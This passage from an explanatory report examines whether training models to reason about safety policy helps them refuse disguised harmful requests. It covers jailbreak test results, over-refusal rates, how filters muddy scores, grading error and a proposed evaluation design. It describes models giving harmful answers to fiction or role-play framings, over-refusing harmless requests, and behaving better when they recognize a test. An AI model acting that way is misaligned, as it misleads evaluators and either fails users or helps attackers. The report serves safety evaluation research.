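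Gick and Holyoak then looked for ways to help people make the connection without a hint. In experiments published in 1983, they added a statement of the general principle to the story, showed a diagram of it, or asked people to summarize the story. With a single story, none of these helped much. When people read two stories with the same structure and described what the stories had in common, many worked out the principle. The better they described the principle, the more likely they were to solve the tumor puzzle. Stating the principle or showing the diagram also helped a lot when people read two stories.

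The analogy experiments suggest that a written safety rule will transfer best when the model also sees it applied to several cases that look different on the surface. Deliberative alignment provides both the rule and many cases. Unlike a student reading two stories, a model may have seen thousands of relevant examples in pretraining. The experiments are therefore a reason to vary the forms of request in the training data, but they can't show how much variety a model needs.

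### Explaining examples to oneself

In deliberative alignment, a model learns by imitating traces that explain why a rule applies to a request. Researchers have tested whether producing explanations helps people apply what they learn to new situations. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud while they studied worked examples in physics. The students who later solved the most problems had explained far more of the steps to themselves, often by connecting them to principles in the textbook. The study was small, and the better students may have explained more only because they understood more.

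In later experiments, researchers avoided this problem by choosing who would explain. In 1994, Chi's team asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain each line of a passage about the human circulatory system, while ten others read the passage twice. The students who explained learned more. In 2006, Bethany Rittle-Johnson taught 85 children to solve equations with numbers on both sides of the equals sign. She gave some a procedure and had others invent one, and in each group she asked only some to explain why answers were right or wrong. Explaining helped the children solve unfamiliar kinds of equation whether or not they had been taught a procedure. It did not improve their scores on a separate test of the underlying concept, so they got better at adapting a method but may not have understood it more deeply.

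A 2018 meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons from 64 reports and found that prompting learners to explain had an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. That is about nine times the average effect of slow thinking in Rehren's analysis, though the two figures measure different things. Better understanding should move people toward the right answer to a physics problem, but a sacrificial dilemma may not have a right answer.

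The learners in these experiments wrote or spoke their own explanations, whereas a model fine-tuned on another model's traces learns from explanations it didn't produce. ThinkSafe comes closer to self-explanation because it trains a model on its own reasoning, but its advantage over STAR-1, which uses another model's traces, varied between models. The human research can't show which source of explanations is better for a model.

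Explaining can also lead people to apply a rule too widely. In 2013, Joseph Jay Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder asked people to learn categories in which a general pattern had exceptions. Those who had to explain why each item belonged to its category learned the exceptions less well, because they kept looking for a pattern that covered everything. A model that learns to explain why requests are harmful could similarly refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Adding such harmless requests to the training data can reduce these refusals, as it did with STAR-1.

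## What tests of released models show

Most controlled comparisons between reasoning and direct refusals used small open models. The reasoning models people use in late 2026 have had far more safety training, and outside testers regularly try to get harmful answers out of them. The best models now resist most single jailbreak attempts, but testers broke the safeguards of others from the same year with little effort. It is hard to tell how much reasoning about policy contributes, because published scores combine its effect with those of filters, other training and prior exposure to the attacks.

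### How the Artificial Analysis Safety Index works

The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index combines versions of four public evaluations with a new one, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). One of the public evaluations is Fortress, which Ri and colleagues also drew on. Fortress tests requests such as how to cause a chemical plant accident, framed as a training exercise, whereas an analyst might reasonably ask for a summary of public reporting on such an accident (Scale AI, *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer*, 2026).

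The index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. It then combines the refusal rate on the harmful requests, $R$, with the compliance rate on the harmless ones, $C$, in a mean that gives more weight to refusals. The simplest mean of this kind is

$$S = wR + (1-w)\,C, \qquad w > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds of the score, a model that refused 96% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 87.3, the same as a model that refused 88% and answered 86%. Assessing how models handle disguised requests therefore requires the separate rates, ideally from the adversarial part alone.

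Artificial Analysis limited this version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, such as bias, and areas where context matters a lot, such as data privacy. This makes answers easier to grade but removes many of the borderline cases where careful reasoning about a policy could make the most difference. The firm calls the index a starting point and plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks.

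The index is meant to show what a motivated attacker would encounter, so Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. A proprietary model can score well because a filter in front of it blocked the request. The firm therefore distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the API, the interface software uses to access the model. Otherwise, an open-weight model might look worse than a proprietary one even if the proprietary model itself refuses no more often.

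### Models that held and models that broke

The security company Gray Swan tests new models with private prompts and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's chemical and biological weapons benchmarks measure the chance that a model helps with these weapons in one jailbreak attempt, which may take several turns of conversation.

FAR.AI, a safety research organization, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably break a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its results for four models, which it tested under identical conditions on chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

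| Tester and date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% of chemical attempts succeeded |
| Gray Swan, November 18, 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% of chemical and 6.2% of biological attempts succeeded |
| FAR.AI, July 29, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Held |
| FAR.AI, July 29, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Held |
| FAR.AI, July 29, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Broke for under $300 |
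| FAR.AI, July 29, 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Broke for under $300 |

A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent. A request that fails once may be one the model would always refuse, but an attacker can also learn from failures.

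All the models in the table can reason, so reasoning alone doesn't explain why some refused disguised harmful requests and others complied. The companies also differ in their safety data, their policies and the filters around their models.

### Thinking modes in Anthropic's system cards

Comparing one model with thinking on and off would remove many of these differences. Developers are in the best position to do this because they can run the model without its filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, comes close to such a comparison. Its tests cover harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with production filters switched off. A response to a harmful request passes if it doesn't facilitate the harm, so both refusals and safe partial answers pass.

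The table converts Anthropic's figures into error rates. The models had no system prompt on the API, but on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, they had one containing safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
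| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

Opus 5 gave fewer than half as many harmful answers on claude.ai as through the API, and it also refused more harmless requests. It always thinks on claude.ai, whereas the API figures combine results with thinking on and off. The system prompt also differed, so the comparison can't show whether thinking helped. Anthropic attributes the improvement to the prompt's safety instructions.

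The pooled figures don't show how results differed with and without thinking. If each mode supplied half of the API results, the 3.66% could be an average of 0% with thinking and 7.32% without it, or the reverse. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a higher over-refusal rate with extended thinking than without it, but the overall rate was only 0.23%. In the tests of browser agents built on Opus 4.8, attacks almost never worked in either mode.

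Most of the evidence on effort settings for OpenAI's models comes from outside researchers, and it is mixed. Higher effort helped the gpt-oss models but not GPT-5.

Even a well-controlled comparison of a model with thinking on and off would test only whether thinking helps it refuse disguised harmful requests, not whether reasoning about safety policy does. With thinking off, the model still retains what it learned from training on reasoning traces that cite its safety rules. It may also have had less safety training in that mode, which could exaggerate the benefit of thinking.

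Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and found that, across several subjects, Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mockup, fiction or role play. In long conversations about child safety, it sometimes accepted a stated research purpose and gave too much detail, though it refused once bad intent became more apparent. In all these cases, the user disguised the purpose of the request. The small models trained to reason also had the most trouble with this kind of disguise.

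Opus 5 explained its refusals more fully than Opus 4.8, often discussing why a request was a problem. Occasionally the explanation helped the user. For example, when it refused to help with coordinated fake posting on social media, it gave enough detail for the user to anticipate how platforms detect such posts. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than Sonnet 4.6 did.

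### What the filters contribute

FAR.AI tested each company's safeguards as a whole. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that these can include training the model to refuse, filters that screen prompts and answers, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before it answers. Testing them together is the right way for a company to decide whether a product is safe enough to release, but it can't show which safeguard stopped an attack.

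According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when separate classifiers detect a request to Claude Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A tester who sends Fable 5 a disguised request for malware may therefore end up grading Opus 4.8.

Anthropic released Fable 5's underlying model to a small number of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. With production filters off, Mythos 5 gave harmful answers to 2.91% of the requests in the Opus 5 system card's test, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. The two figures are within each other's margins of error, as expected if the test measures the model alone.

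Anthropic's tests of cyber misuse, by contrast, kept the safeguards on. An automated attacker could call Opus 5 up to 400 times per task, see when it was blocked, and go back to try something else. It rarely succeeded. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 100 hours and completed one task. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and completed none. These are strong results for the whole system, but they are consistent with the model's weakness to fictional framings, because the classifiers may have stopped attacks that would have worked on the model alone.

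Some testers try to separate the model's refusals from the provider's filtering by excluding blocked requests. Ubicloud, a cloud company, leaves out prompts that the provider blocked before they reached the model and reports them separately. If a filter blocks 80 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 15 of the other 20, counting every block as a refusal gives an attack success rate of 5%, while excluding the blocked requests gives 25%. The second figure describes the model's behavior, but only on requests that got past the filter. If the filter catches the most obvious requests, the model's attack success rate on all 100 without the filter would probably be below 25%.

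Filters also change over time. Opus 5's safeguards allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's had blocked, and Anthropic later made the same change for Fable 5.1. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* argues that scores without the classifiers describe a model the public can't use, and that the system being scored keeps changing when they are included. The paper is about capability tests, but its argument applies equally to refusals. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, also from FAR.AI, proposes that companies publish results from both before and after they add safety measures. For disguised requests, a third set of results, from the safety-trained model without its filters, would help.

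### Familiar attacks and recognizable tests

Many public safety tests no longer separate good models from excellent ones. Stanford AIMS Lab marks two of them, *XSTest* and *HarmBench*, as saturated, meaning that most models now score near the top. A developer can also train on the prompts or on published attacks that resemble them. Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, so its training data could include any jailbreak described online before then.

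Private prompts reduce this risk. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the share of private data from 25% to 45% in a different index, which measures how well models make decisions. It also dropped a saturated safety test called WildGuardTest. But a private prompt can still use a familiar technique. Gray Swan keeps its test items secret but takes its attacks from public competitions, and the adversarial part of the Safety Index deliberately uses common techniques. A good score on either shows that a model resists known kinds of attack, but is weak evidence that it would resist disguises nobody has tried.

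A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations of being evaluated. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while most other results changed little. Its ordinary test scores may therefore make it look slightly safer than it is in real use. But the suppression could also have weakened a general suspicion of odd requests, which would be useful outside tests too.

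A model that refuses a test prompt because it looks like a jailbreak will also refuse the same jailbreak from a criminal. Recognition is a problem only when the model relies on a clue that real attacks lack, such as the tidy wording of a benchmark, because a criminal who writes untidily may then get an answer.

### Grading when failures are rare

Two teams can use the same benchmark but measure different things. The version of HarmBench in Stanford's collection sends each harmful request directly, while the original applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier as the judge. In XSTest's original evaluation, two human annotators and a GPT-4 judge classified the answers. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists sources of its "substantial uncertainty", including errors by the judging model, the choice of prompts, and variation between a model's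 answers to the same prompt.

Grading errors matter more as models improve. Let $a$ be the true share of harmful answers, $u$ the share of harmful answers that the grader misses, and $v$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,(1-u) + (1-a)\,v$$

If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and the grader misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are safe. A model that gives no harmful answers would still have a measured rate of 2%. Differences of about one percentage point between leading models may therefore reflect how often the grader misclassifies answers because of their style.

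Reasoning models may be especially prone to this because they are more likely to discuss a sensitive subject without giving dangerous help. OpenAI's researchers encountered this problem in their experiments on thinking time.

### A test with new disguises

A developer would have to train several versions of one model to find out whether reasoning about policy causes refusals to generalize. All versions would start from the same base model without safety training and receive the same harmful and harmless requests and the same amount of reinforcement learning. One version would learn to refuse directly, a second to reason about safety in general terms, and a third to reason about the written policy. Comparing the second and third would show what the policy text adds, which most existing experiments can't show.

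People would invent the disguises only after training ended. Scale Labs has used a similar procedure for one of its adversarial tests. Its testers wrote 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without aiming them at any model, and the person who selected the final prompts had neither written them nor seen any model's answers. Some disguises should hide a request's content and others its purpose, since reasoning seems to help with these to different degrees.

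Each disguise would also need a harmless counterpart, such as a recipe in the same code or an innocent question inside the same kind of story. The counterparts have two uses. They show whether the model can read the disguise at all, so that confusion doesn't pass for safety, and they reveal a model that refuses anything strange. The quantity to compare is the gap between the two refusal rates:

$$D = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful, disguised}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless, disguised})$$

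The following results are invented to show how this would work.

| Version of the model | Disguised harmful requests refused | Disguised harmless requests refused | Gap, $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| General safety reasoning | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Reasoning about the policy | 85% | 25% | 60 points |
| Refuses anything unusual | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

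The model in the bottom row blocks the most attacks but is the worst at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In this example, policy reasoning would account for 10 points of the gap beyond what general reasoning achieves.

The researchers would run every version without filters. Graders who know the policy would see the plain request next to each answer, without knowing which version wrote it. At least two people should grade each borderline answer, and the results should include how often the graders disagreed. The researchers could make the test harder to recognize by placing the requests in the middle of ordinary-looking conversations, and they could check whether the models' traces mention being tested.

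Outsiders can run part of this test on released models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists GPT-6 Astra with reasoning off and with low reasoning effort as separate entries, so a tester could send the same newly disguised harmful requests to both. This would measure the effect of reasoning in a model people use, but not the effect of training it on a safety policy. Each set of disguises would work only once, because a company can see the prompts sent to its service and may train its next model to handle them.

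The number of disguises matters more than the number of requests. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 430 independent requests per version, but requests in the same disguise tend to succeed or fail together. A test with 40 new disguises and ten requests in each would give much better evidence of generalization than one with four disguises and 100 requests in each.
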